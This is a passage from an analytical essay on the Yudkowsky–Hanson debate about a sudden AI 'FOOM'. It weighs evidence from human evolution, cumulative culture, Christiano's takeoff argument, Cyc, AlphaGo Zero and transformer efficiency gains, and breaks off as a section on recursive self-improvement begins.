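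Donahue's figures imply that humans have about four times as much prefrontal grey matter as chimpanzees. Yudkowsky was comparing humans with a typical primate rather than a chimpanzee, so this doesn't strictly contradict him, but it suggests that his factor of six overstates what changed in our own line. The correction strengthens his second inference, because evolution would then have produced human intelligence with even less extra hardware than he supposed.

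The 95% figure for shared DNA depends on what one counts. Single-letter differences alone come to between 1% and 2%, and also counting the stretches that one species has gained or lost lowers the shared figure to about 95%. In 2025 DongAhn Yoo and colleagues published complete genomes for the great apes, including repetitive regions that earlier methods couldn't read. They found that well over a tenth of the chimpanzee and human genomes don't line up one to one. None of these percentages measures how different the two brain designs are. A difference of 1.5% in three billion letters is about 45 million letters. Most of these differences probably do nothing, but if only one in ten thousand affected the brain, there would be 4,500 relevant differences, which is more than enough for a long cascade.

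The claim of a sudden cultural revolution has held up worst. Its best-known defender, the archaeologist Richard Klein, suspected that a genetic change around 50,000 years ago had altered the brain. Sally McBrearty and Alison Brooks had already argued in "The Revolution That Wasn't", published in 2000, that the supposed signs of modern behaviour, such as pigments, fine blades and long-distance exchange, appeared in Africa at different times over many tens of thousands of years. Archaeologists have since found engraved ochre in South Africa that is more than 70,000 years old and shell beads in Morocco that are about twice that age.

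Genetic evidence also counts against a crucial mutation 50,000 years ago. The ancestors of some southern African peoples began to separate from other populations well over 100,000 years ago, and their descendants have the same capacity for language and art as everyone else. The mutation would therefore have had to spread to all of them later. Art and elaborate tools do become much more common after 50,000 years ago, particularly in Europe, but migration, larger populations and better preservation could explain this without any change in the brain. The inference to a threshold then rests mostly on the short time since humans and chimpanzees split and on their similar anatomy.

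### Culture as the missing ingredient

Many anthropologists think that comparing individual brains does not explain the gap. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich have argued that the distinctive human trait is cumulative culture, meaning that people copy skills well enough for each generation to add to what it inherits. Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) describes European explorers who starved in places where local people had lived comfortably for centuries. The explorers had normal human brains but lacked the inherited knowledge of what to eat and how to prepare it.

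An experiment by Esther Herrmann and her colleagues in 2007 supports the same conclusion. They gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees and 105 children aged about two and a half. On problems about space, quantity and cause, both groups succeeded about 68% of the time. On social problems, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children succeeded about 74% of the time and the chimpanzees about 36%. This is good evidence that social learning develops early in humans, but weaker evidence that humans and chimpanzees hardly differ in other abilities, since a child's brain still has many years to develop.

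Culture can also turn a gradual change into an abrupt one. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, an essay on the evidence from human evolution, cites work by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy each other. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, the skill passes through about ten learners on average before someone gets it wrong. At 95% it passes through about twenty, and at 99% about a hundred. A species whose copying improves steadily will therefore retain few skills for a long time and then start to accumulate many.

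On this account there was a threshold, but developers probably can't cross it again with AI, because a language model that learns from human writing starts with a large part of human culture. Hanson, who credited much of humanity's rise to culture, could also reply that a whole population advanced by sharing ideas, which is closer to the broad growth he expected than to one mind pulling ahead.

Yudkowsky raised this objection himself and answered it. He agreed that the more of the gap we attribute to population and language, the less we can attribute to better brains, but he thought the causes worked together. Even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, he argued, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. He also doubted that humans had fully crossed the threshold of communication. People pass on knowledge slowly and with many errors,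 whereas AIs might copy complete skills to each other. He guessed that we may be closer to 1% of the way across than 99%.

However, he recognized that the first 1% of sharing could be worth more than the rest. A thousand people who share a little of what they learn might outdo a hundred million who share nothing, but it doesn't follow that a thousand who share perfectly would outdo a hundred million who share imperfectly. His best counterevidence was the printing press. It made sharing more efficient long after people had language and writing, and he thought it brought gains well above those of either. This suggests that better communication could bring further gains, but printing spread through many countries and took centuries to have its full effect.

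Yudkowsky also disputed the claim that humans are already fully general and can understand anything understandable. He argued that many people try to learn linear algebra and fail, and that an immortal person with endless paper could in principle simulate von Neumann's brain by hand without understanding what von Neumann understood. He thought it very unlikely that a species as young as ours had already passed every large threshold, and he could point to abilities we lack, such as rewriting our own source code or expanding onto new hardware. This is a good reason to think further thresholds may exist, but it doesn't show that the next one is close or that an AI would cross it quickly.

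### What evolution was selecting for

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, accepted that humans had pulled away from chimpanzees quickly but denied that we should expect AI to do the same. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he argued that natural selection had not been selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture, because these abilities barely affected how many offspring a chimpanzee had. Simple changes might therefore have made chimpanzees much better at them, but natural selection did not favor those changes for millions of years. Once circumstances changed and these abilities helped individuals leave more offspring, progress was rapid because the easy improvements were still available.

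Evolution is also poorly suited to selecting for culture. It doesn't favor traits because they will help distant descendants, and an individual gains little from teaching others, even if the group gains enormously. AI developers, in contrast, try to make their systems useful, so they have a strong incentive to look for a simple change that would make a product ten times better. Christiano therefore expected usefulness to improve fairly continuously, with weaker but still valuable systems before the powerful ones. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that designs ever better products but forgets to set up a sales department. Its sales leap when it finally sets one up, but few companies that care about profit would forget to do so.

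One of Yudkowsky's readers offered a related explanation in 2010. Chimpanzees are superb at perception, movement and social reasoning but very poor at handling symbols, so adding this one ability to an already highly developed brain had an enormous effect. Computers have handled symbols well from the beginning, so AI could repeat the human jump only if developers neglected some other crucial ability for a long time while everything else advanced. Even then the lead might not last, because engineers constantly copy one another's ideas, whereas chimpanzees can't acquire human genes.

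Yudkowsky agreed with the biological part of this second point, writing that hominids would not have pulled far ahead if their genetic improvements had been spreading to other primates. The human case therefore supports a local FOOM only if AI projects are as closed to each other as separate species. Some secrecy is realistic, but researchers change jobs, publish papers and study rival products.

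*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes Yudkowsky's reply to Christiano from their direct debate on the question in late 2021. He said that chimpanzees are nearly useless because they aren't general. Humans were never selected for building nuclear plants either, he argued, but selection for chipping handaxes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans happened to produce brains that could scale up to nuclear engineering with some added knowledge and no new brain design. He conceded that the path should look "at least somewhat different" when developers aim for generality from the start. GPT-3, for example, covered a wide range of topics in what he called a shallow way. But he saw no reason to be confident that a nearly human-level AI would have a large share of the impact of a human-level one.

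His reply shows that training on one set of tasks can give abilities far outside it. AI developers have seen this too, since models trained to predict text can also translate and write programs. But this doesn't restore the analogy between human evolution and a sudden jump in AI. Developers test for such abilities, sell them and train for more of them, so they have a chance to pick up the early and partial versions that natural selection ignored. The essay's author concluded that nobody should put much weight on the chimpanzee case, and complained that Yudkowsky kept using it while warning others against analogies.

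Christiano's argument also has a weak point, because researchers overlook things too. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* gives the example of neural networks, which much of the field dismissed after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*. It also raises the question of whether anyone who had seen only chimpanzees would have predicted huge benefits from cultural learning. An automatic training process sets the details of a modern AI, and developers may miss a simple improvement because they don't understand what that process is doing. They may also be unable to specify the ability they want and train for something easier to measure, which would repeat evolution's mistake.

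The essay's author gave rough probabilities for the claims in dispute: a 50% chance that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, but only a 30% chance that humans will continually pursue every simple and powerful change to their AIs. The author also weighed three explanations for why other species never developed advanced culture. The one closest to Christiano's, that evolution didn't directly select for it, got 45%. The author gave 40% to the explanation that culture isn't much use until other mental abilities are already strong, and 15% to the explanation that it is too complex for animals without those abilities. Either of the last two would make sudden gains in AI more plausible, because a new ability could become valuable or easy to add once its prerequisites were in place.

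People can fill the gaps in what an AI can do, which is one reason to still expect smoother progress. A program that writes good code but can't plan a project is worth using alongside a person who can. An animal has no such help and must be reasonably good at everything it needs to survive. Combined with developers' direct interest in usefulness, this makes Christiano's objection fairly strong against the threshold inference as a prediction about AI, but weaker as a claim that no threshold exists. A partial system can be commercially useful long before it can do AI research by itself, and progress on that ability could still be uneven.

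### Did brains become harder to improve?

The second inference rests on the pace of hominid evolution and doesn't depend on a jump. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky argued that if each improvement to hominid brains had been much harder than the last, later stages should have taken far longer than earlier ones. But in his example, the change from *Australopithecus*, a small-brained early hominid, to *Homo erectus* took 3.2 million years, and the change from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* took only 1.8 million. He admitted that these species are arbitrary markers, but claimed more broadly that brain size, tools, campfires and the anatomy of the throat appear to advance at a steady or slightly increasing rate.

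This evidence is limited. Nobody has a common scale for measuring intelligence from campfires and throat anatomy, and a brain could grow steadily even if each added gram contributed less to intelligence than the one before.

Yudkowsky had a better argument, based on energy. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. A mutation might let it do the same work on 19%. If extra thinking brought little benefit, or extra neurons brought little extra thinking, selection should then favour a smaller brain that does the same work on less energy. Hominid brains grew instead. Yudkowsky inferred that better algorithms had made additional brain tissue more worthwhile, just as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total.

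This shows that larger brains were an advantage over a long period, but not whether the benefit per neuron was rising or falling. Meat and cooked food may have made energy easier for early humans to get, in which case a bigger brain could have been a net benefit even as each extra neuron contributed less. Yudkowsky also noted that Neanderthals may have had larger brains than we do, and he thought the returns on brain size might have levelled off in recent evolutionary history. Difficult childbirth could have limited head size, but he doubted that humans were at that limit. He concluded that the record provides very little evidence about the exact shape of the curve, and mainly rules out the idea that better minds always need exponentially more hardware.

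Yudkowsky used two standard results from population genetics to answer a possible objection, that evolution kept up its pace only because selection on brains became a thousand times more intense. A new mutation that raises its bearer's expected number of offspring by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading to the whole population. If it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. The table applies these formulas to a population of 500,000, with 25 years to a generation.

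| Advantage (s) | Chance of spreading | Generations needed | Years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 | 220,000 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 | 2.2 million |

If the benefit of each improvement had been a hundred times smaller, a single one would have needed more than two million years to spread, and most would have disappeared, so evolution would nearly have stopped. Even with an advantage of 3%, only about 320 changes could spread one after another in seven million years, although many others could spread at the same time. A change that depends on an earlier one gains little until the earlier one is common. Yudkowsky used this limit on successive changes to explain why human brains still look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains.

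The calculation puts a lower limit on how much each change helped reproduction, not on how much it improved thinking. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in the case of sexual selection, where everyone prefers the cleverest mate and a slight lead can bring a large reproductive advantage. He thought this would lower the estimate only to some degree. But the cascade he described in 2008 relied on this kind of competition, through both politics and the preference for witty mates. If people mostly used their brains to compete with each other, tiny gains in intelligence could have brought large gains in offspring for millions of years. An AI working on protein folding gets no such advantage from being slightly better than a rival.

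Yudkowsky also argued from the absence of competitors. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has taken over by having far better poison than its nearest rival. If improving a brain had become steadily harder, he expected other species to have nearly caught up with us, perhaps with chimpanzees using a simple form of language. But Neanderthals and other close relatives existed alongside our ancestors until about 40,000 years ago, so our ancestors had near rivals for most of the time their intelligence was evolving. And if Christiano was right, evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for the abilities that set humans apart.

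Applying this to AI also requires assuming that what was easy for evolution will be easy for engineers. Yudkowsky argued that it would be, because engineers can plan a whole design in advance, whereas evolution has to reach it through small steps that must each be an advantage. Freely rotating wheels are efficient, for example, but evolution has produced them only a handful of times. He would therefore have been astonished if engineers took eighty years to build a mind like that of *Homo erectus* and then another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*, since most of the brain would already be in place.

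AI has not followed this route. Language models can write essays and solve mathematical problems, while robots still lack much of a chimpanzee's skill at moving and handling objects. Yudkowsky allowed that engineers might match an early human's performance without building anything like an early human. Where they do, the relative difficulty of the evolutionary stages is a poor guide to what comes next.

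### Whether we would see the failures

Intelligence might look easy to evolve only because we live on a planet where it did. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this problem in 2012, and Yudkowsky explained their main result with an analogy about lockpickers. Each lockpicker has five hours to open five locks, and every lock takes longer than five hours on average. Very few succeed. Among those who do, a lock that normally takes a hundred hours takes no longer, on average, than one that normally takes ten. A harder lock reduces the number of people who succeed but hardly affects how long they take to open it.

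If the evolution of intelligence involved several very unlikely steps, observers like us should find them spread roughly evenly through their planet's history, however hard each one was. With five such steps in four billion years, the chance that at least one falls within a particular seven million years is about 1%. The chance is about 6% for the roughly fifty million years since our ancestors were at the level of a mouse. Yudkowsky concluded that a hidden obstacle probably lies further back, for instance between spiders and lizards, and that getting from chimpanzee-level to human intelligence was about as easy as it looks.

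This is a reasonable defence of the second inference, but it applies only to the climb. The unlikely event could have been the arrival of circumstances that favoured intelligence, such as those of a social ape with free hands and plenty of food. The rest might then have followed quickly. That would fit Christiano's account well, and it would mean the climb was fast because conditions were unusually favourable.

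### How much survives

The threshold inference adds little to the case for a FOOM. The evidence that the human lead appeared suddenly has weakened since 2008, and the best explanations of that lead depend on culture and on a shift in what selection favoured. These explanations give little reason to expect a similar jump in AI, because AI systems already learn from human culture and their developers have always tried to make them useful. Yudkowsky himself called the evidence light from the start.

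The second inference holds in a narrower form. Human brains show that a mind can go from roughly a chimpanzee's abilities to a human's with three or four times the hardware and many small design changes. Anyone who claims that such gains always require a hundredfold increase in computing power has to explain why brains were an exception. But AI developers haven't yet matched this efficiency. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* notes that GPT-3 had about a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) as its predecessor, GPT-2. The brain is evidence that more efficient designs exist, but developers or their AIs still have to find them.

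The evidence from hominid evolution also ends at the human level. Yudkowsky saw no reason for progress to become much harder just above that level, and he pointed to how badly designed humans are for many tasks. Most people, for example, can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. This makes it plausible that better minds are possible, but it is a separate argument from psychology and engineering. Hominid evolution doesn't show how hard such minds are to build. It also can't support a timescale of weeks, since the change from ape to human took some 300,000 generations.

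## Insight and the size of innovations

Natural selection was slow to produce human intelligence partly because it can only try small changes to what already exists. Yudkowsky thought people search for solutions in a different and much faster way. He called the difference insight, and he expected it to cause sudden gains in AI. Hanson replied that most progress, in AI as elsewhere, comes from many small improvements. Researchers can partly test who is right, and there has been a good deal of evidence from AI since 2008.

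### General rules and special cases

In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky gives calculus as an example of an insight that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. Newton used it to study motion and gravity, but it works on anything that changes smoothly. Someone who understands what makes an idea good can separate it from the problem it first solved. This is how people separated calculus from gravity, and the general idea of mathematical physics from calculus.

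For contrast, Yudkowsky imagined creatures that evolve arithmetic piece by piece. They first evolve the ability to add 5 to things, which helps them survive, and later to add 6 to odd numbers. Eventually their special cases cover almost every sum they meet, so general addition would bring no further advantage and never evolves. Such a creature would need to store 10,000 separate facts to add every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, while a child who knows the 100 sums of single digits and the rule for carrying can add all of these pairs and larger numbers too.

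He suggested that people may have a trace of this, since we recognize up to about five objects at a glance but have to count seven. Language models are a closer match. Training, like evolution, keeps whatever works on the training problems. In "Arithmetic Without Algorithms" (2024), Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reported that several models add and subtract with a large collection of rough rules, each responding to a pattern such as a number within a certain range.

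Evolution has occasionally produced something close to an insight. The ribosome could make far more kinds of protein than cells were using when it first appeared, so it made many later adaptations easier to evolve. Yudkowsky thought the learning rules built into neurons might have done the same.

An insight makes many problems easier at once, including unrelated ones, whereas a step in a cascade opens the way to a particular next step, as debt records did for writing. One insight can lead to another, as has often happened in human history. But Yudkowsky noted that insights don't form a cycle, because nobody can repeat Newton's reasoning to get a calculus twice as powerful. A large insight therefore doesn't guarantee that another will follow soon.

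Chess gives a rough idea of how much insight helps. Michael Vassar had remarked that people rise in chess rank roughly in proportion to how long they study, whereas a search program usually needs exponentially more time to make the same gains. Yudkowsky found this natural, because Deep Blue, the IBM computer that narrowly beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched through moves, while Kasparov searched through regularities he had learned. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second. If Kasparov considered two or three, his understanding made up for a nearly hundred-million-fold difference in search speed.

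But that understanding was not a single idea. The psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon estimated in 1973 that a chess master knows tens of thousands of patterns, learned over many years of play. Much of what looks like insight may be accumulated content, which Hanson thought mattered most.

### The two predictions

Yudkowsky predicted from this that programmers who have an insight into intelligence may gain a sudden advantage over those who lack it, and that an AI's growth will jump once it can do AI theory.

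The problem with the first prediction is that an abstract idea is easy to pass on. Newton worked out calculus in the mid-1660s and kept it mostly to himself. Leibniz found it independently about ten years later and published it in 1684. Secrecy gave Newton that lead when very few people were working on such problems. An important idea in AI may fit into a ten-page paper, and thousands of researchers are looking for such ideas. A team might still keep one to itself for some months, which would be long enough if a FOOM took weeks. The first prediction therefore matters mainly if the second is also right.

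Yudkowsky explained the second in "Hard Takeoff". He thought an AI had to be able to rewrite *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, and not just edit its own source code. Until then, it could only make improvements within its programmers' understanding of intelligence. He expected "the real FOOM" when it could change that understanding. He guessed that the AI would gain this ability at about the time its design could handle whatever humans handle, though he called this intuition untrustworthy.

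One reader objected that such a requirement could give people years or decades of warning, because they would see weaker systems first. The objection has turned out to be a good one. AI research involves many tasks, including reading papers, writing code, running experiments and deciding which questions are worth asking. As of 2026, AI systems do some of these well and others badly, so they are gaining the ability to do AI theory one part at a time.

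A late jump is still possible. Suppose research is a series of tasks and AI does some of them in almost no time. If AI does half the work, research goes twice as fast. At 90% it goes ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the gain comes when AI takes over the last remaining tasks. Yudkowsky's threshold could therefore exist even though the skills behind it develop gradually, provided that nothing else, such as the time needed for experiments, becomes a bottleneck.

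Another reader, luzr, doubted that an AI would get far by studying its own code. He expected the code to be short and already well optimized, and the mind itself to be stored in a vast number of learned coefficients and connections that nobody could follow. This describes modern neural networks well. Such an AI can't improve itself much by rewriting a few lines of code. As luzr allowed, it can still build a better successor, but only as fast as a new training run allows.

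### Magic

The last item on Yudkowsky's original list, magic, is about insights we can't anticipate. He compared a superhuman mind's inventions to a gun as a wolf would see it, or to genetic engineering from the standpoint of natural selection. Becoming more capable is useful for almost any goal, so he expected a smarter mind to look hard for ways to do it, and to find larger jumps than he could imagine. He wrote that anyone who built such a mind and saw it go FOOM faster than seemed possible would have "no right to complain".

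A mind that can consider every plan we can, and more, will do at least as well as we would on the same problem, so the result of our best plan is a lower limit on what it can achieve.

The argument doesn't show how far above this limit the AI will get, or that our forecasts are too low. A forecast can also overrate the routes we already see. Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years, but the problem turned out to be harder than he expected. Even a feat that is possible may not be worth anything. Yudkowsky's own example of overcoming an impossibility was turning lead into gold. Physicists at CERN reported in 2025 that collisions in their accelerator had done this, producing about 29 trillionths of a gram over several years.

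### Cyc and the value of knowing a lot

Hanson first argued that content matters more than architecture when he defended Cyc, a hand-written database of common-sense knowledge. Its founder, Douglas Lenat, had earlier built EURISKO, a program that could modify its own rules. Yudkowsky thought EURISKO had stalled for lack of insight, and wrote that Lenat had since been wasting his life on Cyc.

Hanson replied a few days later with "I Heart Cyc", a post included in his e-book with Yudkowsky. He pointed out that Lenat himself had concluded from EURISKO that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. Lenat thought people should enter knowledge by hand until a system knew enough to ask questions, read and learn for itself. Hanson found this reasonable, and observed that if architecture is overrated, a FOOM caused by a new architecture is less plausible. He said no other source came near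 Cyc in size, scope and integration, and he expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat believed.

Yudkowsky answered that nobody can explain to a chimpanzee that Paris is the capital of France, although a chimpanzee's mind is far more sophisticated than Cyc. A reader called Marcello used the game of Go to make the same point. Many books could help a person become a strong amateur, but no program then played at that level, even though programmers had access to the same books. He concluded that collecting information is the easy part and that an AI's architecture determines whether it can use that information.

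Hanson's forecast about Cyc failed. He expected AIs to be able to use Cyc well before they could use ordinary human writing, and one reader asked whether Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would skip curated databases and go straight to Wikipedia, scanned books and the open web. Language models did almost exactly that, and none of the leading ones is built on Cyc. But Lenat's broader claim, that a system needs an enormous amount of knowledge before it can do much, looks much better, since language models need trillions of words of human text. Yudkowsky was right that a program should learn its knowledge rather than have people enter it by hand, but that knowledge did turn out to be a large part of what makes an AI useful, as Hanson had argued.

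### Many modules, many small gains

In an interview with the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy (2016), Hanson gave his main reason for doubting that a few more innovations would be enough. He thinks the brain contains many modules and that a single task may use many of them. The more modules a system has, the less it gains from improving any one. For example, if a task spends equal time in each of twenty modules, making one twice as fast saves 2.5% of the time, and making it infinitely fast saves only 5%.

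Hanson had set out the same view in a 2014 post on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Arjun Panickssery reprinted in *Our Future*, a selection of Hanson's writing. Hanson wrote that a system with broad abilities probably needs thousands of good modules, and that building them would take far more innovation than a single project like the Manhattan Project could manage. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. He compared imagining that one project could invent superintelligence to hearing in the year 1000 that industry is coming and picturing a blacksmith forging it and waving it about in the town square.

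Hanson's 2011 post "The Betterness Explosion" makes the point through parody. He imagined someone who discovers a theory of how to make things better, uses it to improve himself and the theory, and soon rules the world. Nobody worries about this, he argued, because "better" is just a word for whatever we want, and we have no reason to expect a powerful general theory of it. He thought "intelligence" was a similar word for being good at many mental tasks. One commenter replied that better tea and better cars share no mechanism, but different kinds of intelligent behaviour might well share one, and improving it would improve them all.

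The main disagreement is whether each module needs its own improvements. The calculation with twenty modules assumes that each does. If all twenty learn their jobs by the same method, making that method twice as effective could improve all of them. Whether minds work this way is an empirical question that is hard to answer by analyzing the word "intelligence".

Hanson's terms can also make his position look better supported than it is. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's description of the standard scenario, in which a small team finds a big innovation in AI software architecture. In a 2017 post, Hanson defined an architectural change as any discrete change with big consequences. Under that definition, saying that architecture matters little is the same as saying that big innovations are rare, so he needs separate evidence for that claim.

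### How unevenly innovations are distributed

Hanson calls progress "lumpy" if it arrives in a few large steps rather than many small ones. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with a project that studies the future of AI, he gave the example of how the best available locomotive has improved since about 1800. The graph isn't perfectly smooth, but the biggest jumps make up a small part of the total gain. His more general evidence came from citations of research papers. When each paper's citations are divided by the average for its field and year, the distribution is much the same in most fields. He therefore expected AI to be no lumpier than anything else.

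The curve is close to a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the citation count follows a bell curve. Filippo Radicchi and colleagues, who reported the pattern in 2008, put the variance of that bell curve at about 1.3. With that variance, the few greatest papers account for only a small part of the total, as Hanson said. The most cited 1% of papers receive about 12% of all citations, though the top 10% receive about 44%.

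Citations may not measure the size of an advance, since a paper can also be cited because it is useful, famous or a convenient example. Hanson admitted that citations might reflect only an advance's rank within its field. In that case, every field would show the same citation curve however lumpy its real progress was. He thought this would be a surprising coincidence and suggested looking at the value of patents instead.

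Such figures exist, and they count against him. F. M. Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff (2000) found that in several groups of inventions and new companies, the most valuable 10% brought in between 48% and 93% of the total return. Money is an imperfect measure of technical progress, though, since a small improvement can make a fortune in a large market.

A reader of Hanson's blog found an example within AI. Arimaa is a board game designed to be hard for computers, and the programmers of the winning 2015 program had published how much each of their recent changes contributed. The total gain was about 400 Elo points, the unit used to rate chess players. Two changes added about 80 points each, together about 40% of the gain. A few others added 25 to 35 each, and the rest were small. These gains were lumpier than Hanson usually describes, though neither of the two largest changes transformed the program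 by itself.

AI Impacts also looked for sudden jumps in the history of technology, and Katja Grace summarized the results in "Discontinuous progress in history" (2020). The researchers listed successive records for measures such as the height of the tallest structure and extended the earlier trend forward. They then calculated how many years of progress at the old rate each new record was ahead of the trend. If a speed record had been rising by one kilometre an hour each year, a machine that beat the expected record by thirty kilometres an hour would count as a thirty-year jump.

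Across 37 trends, the researchers found ten events that were each clearly worth more than a century of earlier progress, and 53 that were smaller or less certain. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the George Washington Bridge and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship launched in 1858. The researchers deliberately looked at technologies where they suspected a jump, so these counts don't measure how likely any particular technology is to have one, but they do show that large jumps are not extremely rare.

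However, few of these jumps gave anyone much power. The *Great Eastern* lost money, and the 1858 cable failed within about three weeks. Nuclear weapons are the important exception. They raised explosive power per kilogram by the equivalent of several thousand years of earlier progress. Another of Hanson's readers observed that the many advances that led to the bomb added nothing to its yield until all of them were in place. The readers and Hanson could agree on that history, but a FOOM requires a jump of this size in the general ability to get things done.

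### AlphaGo Zero

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one. Yudkowsky said the result supported his side of the debate. Hanson answered that a small team often makes a large gain in one product, whereas an AI with human-level competence in every kind of work would be more like a nation's economy. Nations combine the output of many teams, so single innovations make much less difference to them.

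DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, was more impressive. AlphaGo had begun by studying games between strong human players, but AlphaGo Zero started in 2017 with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee.

Yudkowsky stressed that the program had thrown away everything people had learned about Go and become stronger. It was also simple, whereas Hanson's view suggested that a strong system would need many components from many suppliers. And it had improved extremely fast without self-improvement in the 2008 sense. People had written its learning algorithm, which stayed the same throughout.

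AlphaGo Zero did not persuade Hanson. He compared it to a single large earthquake, which shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes happen. He thought two big jumps in a row would be stronger evidence. He also challenged his critics to assemble a dataset of software projects and show that some kinds of AI were lumpier than the rest.

DeepMind's own tests favour Yudkowsky on architecture, because two architectural choices each made a huge difference to AlphaGo, and Hanson had said that he never saw one do so. Switching to a residual network, in which each layer adds a correction to what it receives, raised the program's strength by more than 600 Elo points. Using one network both to choose moves and to judge positions, instead of a separate network for each, added about 600 more. A player with a 600-point advantage should score about 97% against the weaker one.

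The evidence for Yudkowsky's view is weaker on locality. Researchers at Microsoft had invented the residual network and published it in 2015. Yudkowsky himself wrote that DeepMind's advantage might lie in Google's special chips or in its skill at using existing ideas, and neither is a secret insight into intelligence. In 2018, less than a year after AlphaGo Zero, Facebook released a program that could beat leading professionals.

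Go is also unusually well suited to learning without human knowledge. The rules determine who has won, so a program can play millions of games and score each one correctly with almost no extra computation. Few valuable tasks are like this, since nobody can run a company or test a drug millions of times. More general AI systems again relied on human knowledge, which they learned from text.

### One model or many services

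In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a post from February 2019, Hanson discussed the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal that advanced AI would consist of many separate services, such as translation or planning, often from different companies. Hanson liked the idea. He distinguished the lumpiness of innovations from the lumpiness of tasks. Tasks are lumpy to the extent that one system has to do many of them together because splitting them up would be inefficient.

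The AI researcher Rohin Shah disagreed with Drexler. He argued that deep learning had shown that a system trained on a whole task would outperform one that people had assembled from parts. Hanson thought Shah was exaggerating. He wrote that even the best learning systems of the time had considerable internal structure, that broader ones would need more, and that beginners have always overestimated how easy it is to build large programs without it.

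So far Shah has been mostly right about tasks. A single language model now translates, summarizes, writes programs and answers questions about pictures, which would have required several separate services in 2019. Developers connect the model to other software, such as search engines and tools for running code, so Hanson's structure hasn't disappeared, but the single large model is the most important part.

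Hanson partly acknowledged the change in *Foom Update*, written in May 2022. He agreed that recent systems used fairly simple architectures and very large datasets to do an impressive range of tasks. He also agreed that architecture substantially influenced their performance, but he didn't think its influence was clearly greater than in earlier AI. The new systems did almost no self-improvement, and the best were not much better than the second and third best. He took this as weak evidence against a future in which one system is vastly ahead.

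These were fair observations in 2022, but they support his doubts that an intelligence explosion would be local more than his beliefs about how minds work. The success of one general training method across many tasks is hard to reconcile with a theory in which each of thousands of modules needs its own innovations. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the debate, compares the incidental predictions both men made and gives Hanson a slight advantage overall, though the result could be a draw or a clear win for him depending on how much weight each topic gets.

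Yudkowsky was also wrong about where the insights would come from. In December 2008, he argued against hoping to build an AI without understanding how its intelligence works, and he thought a decisive insight would be a theory of intelligence. Developers instead built large neural networks, kept the designs that performed well, and still only partly understand how they work.

### Where the efficiency gains came from

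The best attempt to measure the size of individual innovations in recent AI is "On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI" (2025) by Hans Gundlach and colleagues. An earlier estimate suggested that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000, halving it about every nine months. Gundlach and colleagues wanted to know which inventions were responsible.

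They first trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period. In these tests, the innovations accounted for a gain of less than ten times. They estimated from other published work that the innovations they hadn't tested added another factor of less than ten. The combined gain was therefore less than 100 times, a tiny part of 22,000.

The team found most of the missing gain when they compared architectures at different sizes. Before 2017, the usual design for language was the LSTM, a network that reads a passage one word at a time. The transformer, which Google researchers introduced that year, compares all the words in a passage with each other at once. Its advantage over the LSTM grew with more computing power, while the advantage of many other innovations hardly changed. By extending these trends to the largest models of 2023, the team could explain a gain of about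 6,900 times, most of it from the transformer.

Suppose a new architecture is three times as efficient as the old one in a small experiment, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in computing power. With 10,000 times as much computing power, the same architecture will be 48 times as efficient as the old one (3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2).

The researchers had to extrapolate a long way to estimate how badly an LSTM would do with the resources of a leading 2023 model, because nobody has trained one at that scale. If their estimate is roughly right, AI progress has been much lumpier than Hanson supposed, with one idea improving large models more than dozens of others combined. The transformer also fits Yudkowsky's definition of an insight quite well, because the same design has made problems involving images, sound and protein structures easier to solve.

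The gain still came gradually. In 2017 the transformer was a moderate improvement in machine translation, and it became more valuable over the next six years as developers bought more computers. This closely fits Hanson's 2014 observation that good software ideas usually have to wait for cheap enough hardware. The benefit also spread beyond one project, because Google published the design and its competitors used it to build models that rivalled Google's own.

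The next such idea might produce its gains faster, because the large clusters now exist. A developer that found an architecture whose advantage grows with scale could get most of the gain in a single training run instead of waiting six years for hardware. With enough secrecy, this would produce the sudden lead that Yudkowsky predicted. But such an architecture looks unimpressive in small experiments, and a team that can only run small experiments might well discard it. The project most likely to recognize its value is one that already has an enormous amount of computing power.

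## Recursion, or improving the thing that does the improving

People who have an insight into AI still think with the same brains afterwards. Yudkowsky expected a much larger effect once an AI could improve the algorithms it thinks with, because each gain would help produce the next. He called this recursion, and his argument depends on it more than on anything else on his list.

### Five levels

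Yudkowsky explained the idea in his post of 1 December 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprinted with some of the comments. He started with what it takes to design a bridge, and sorted the causes into five levels:

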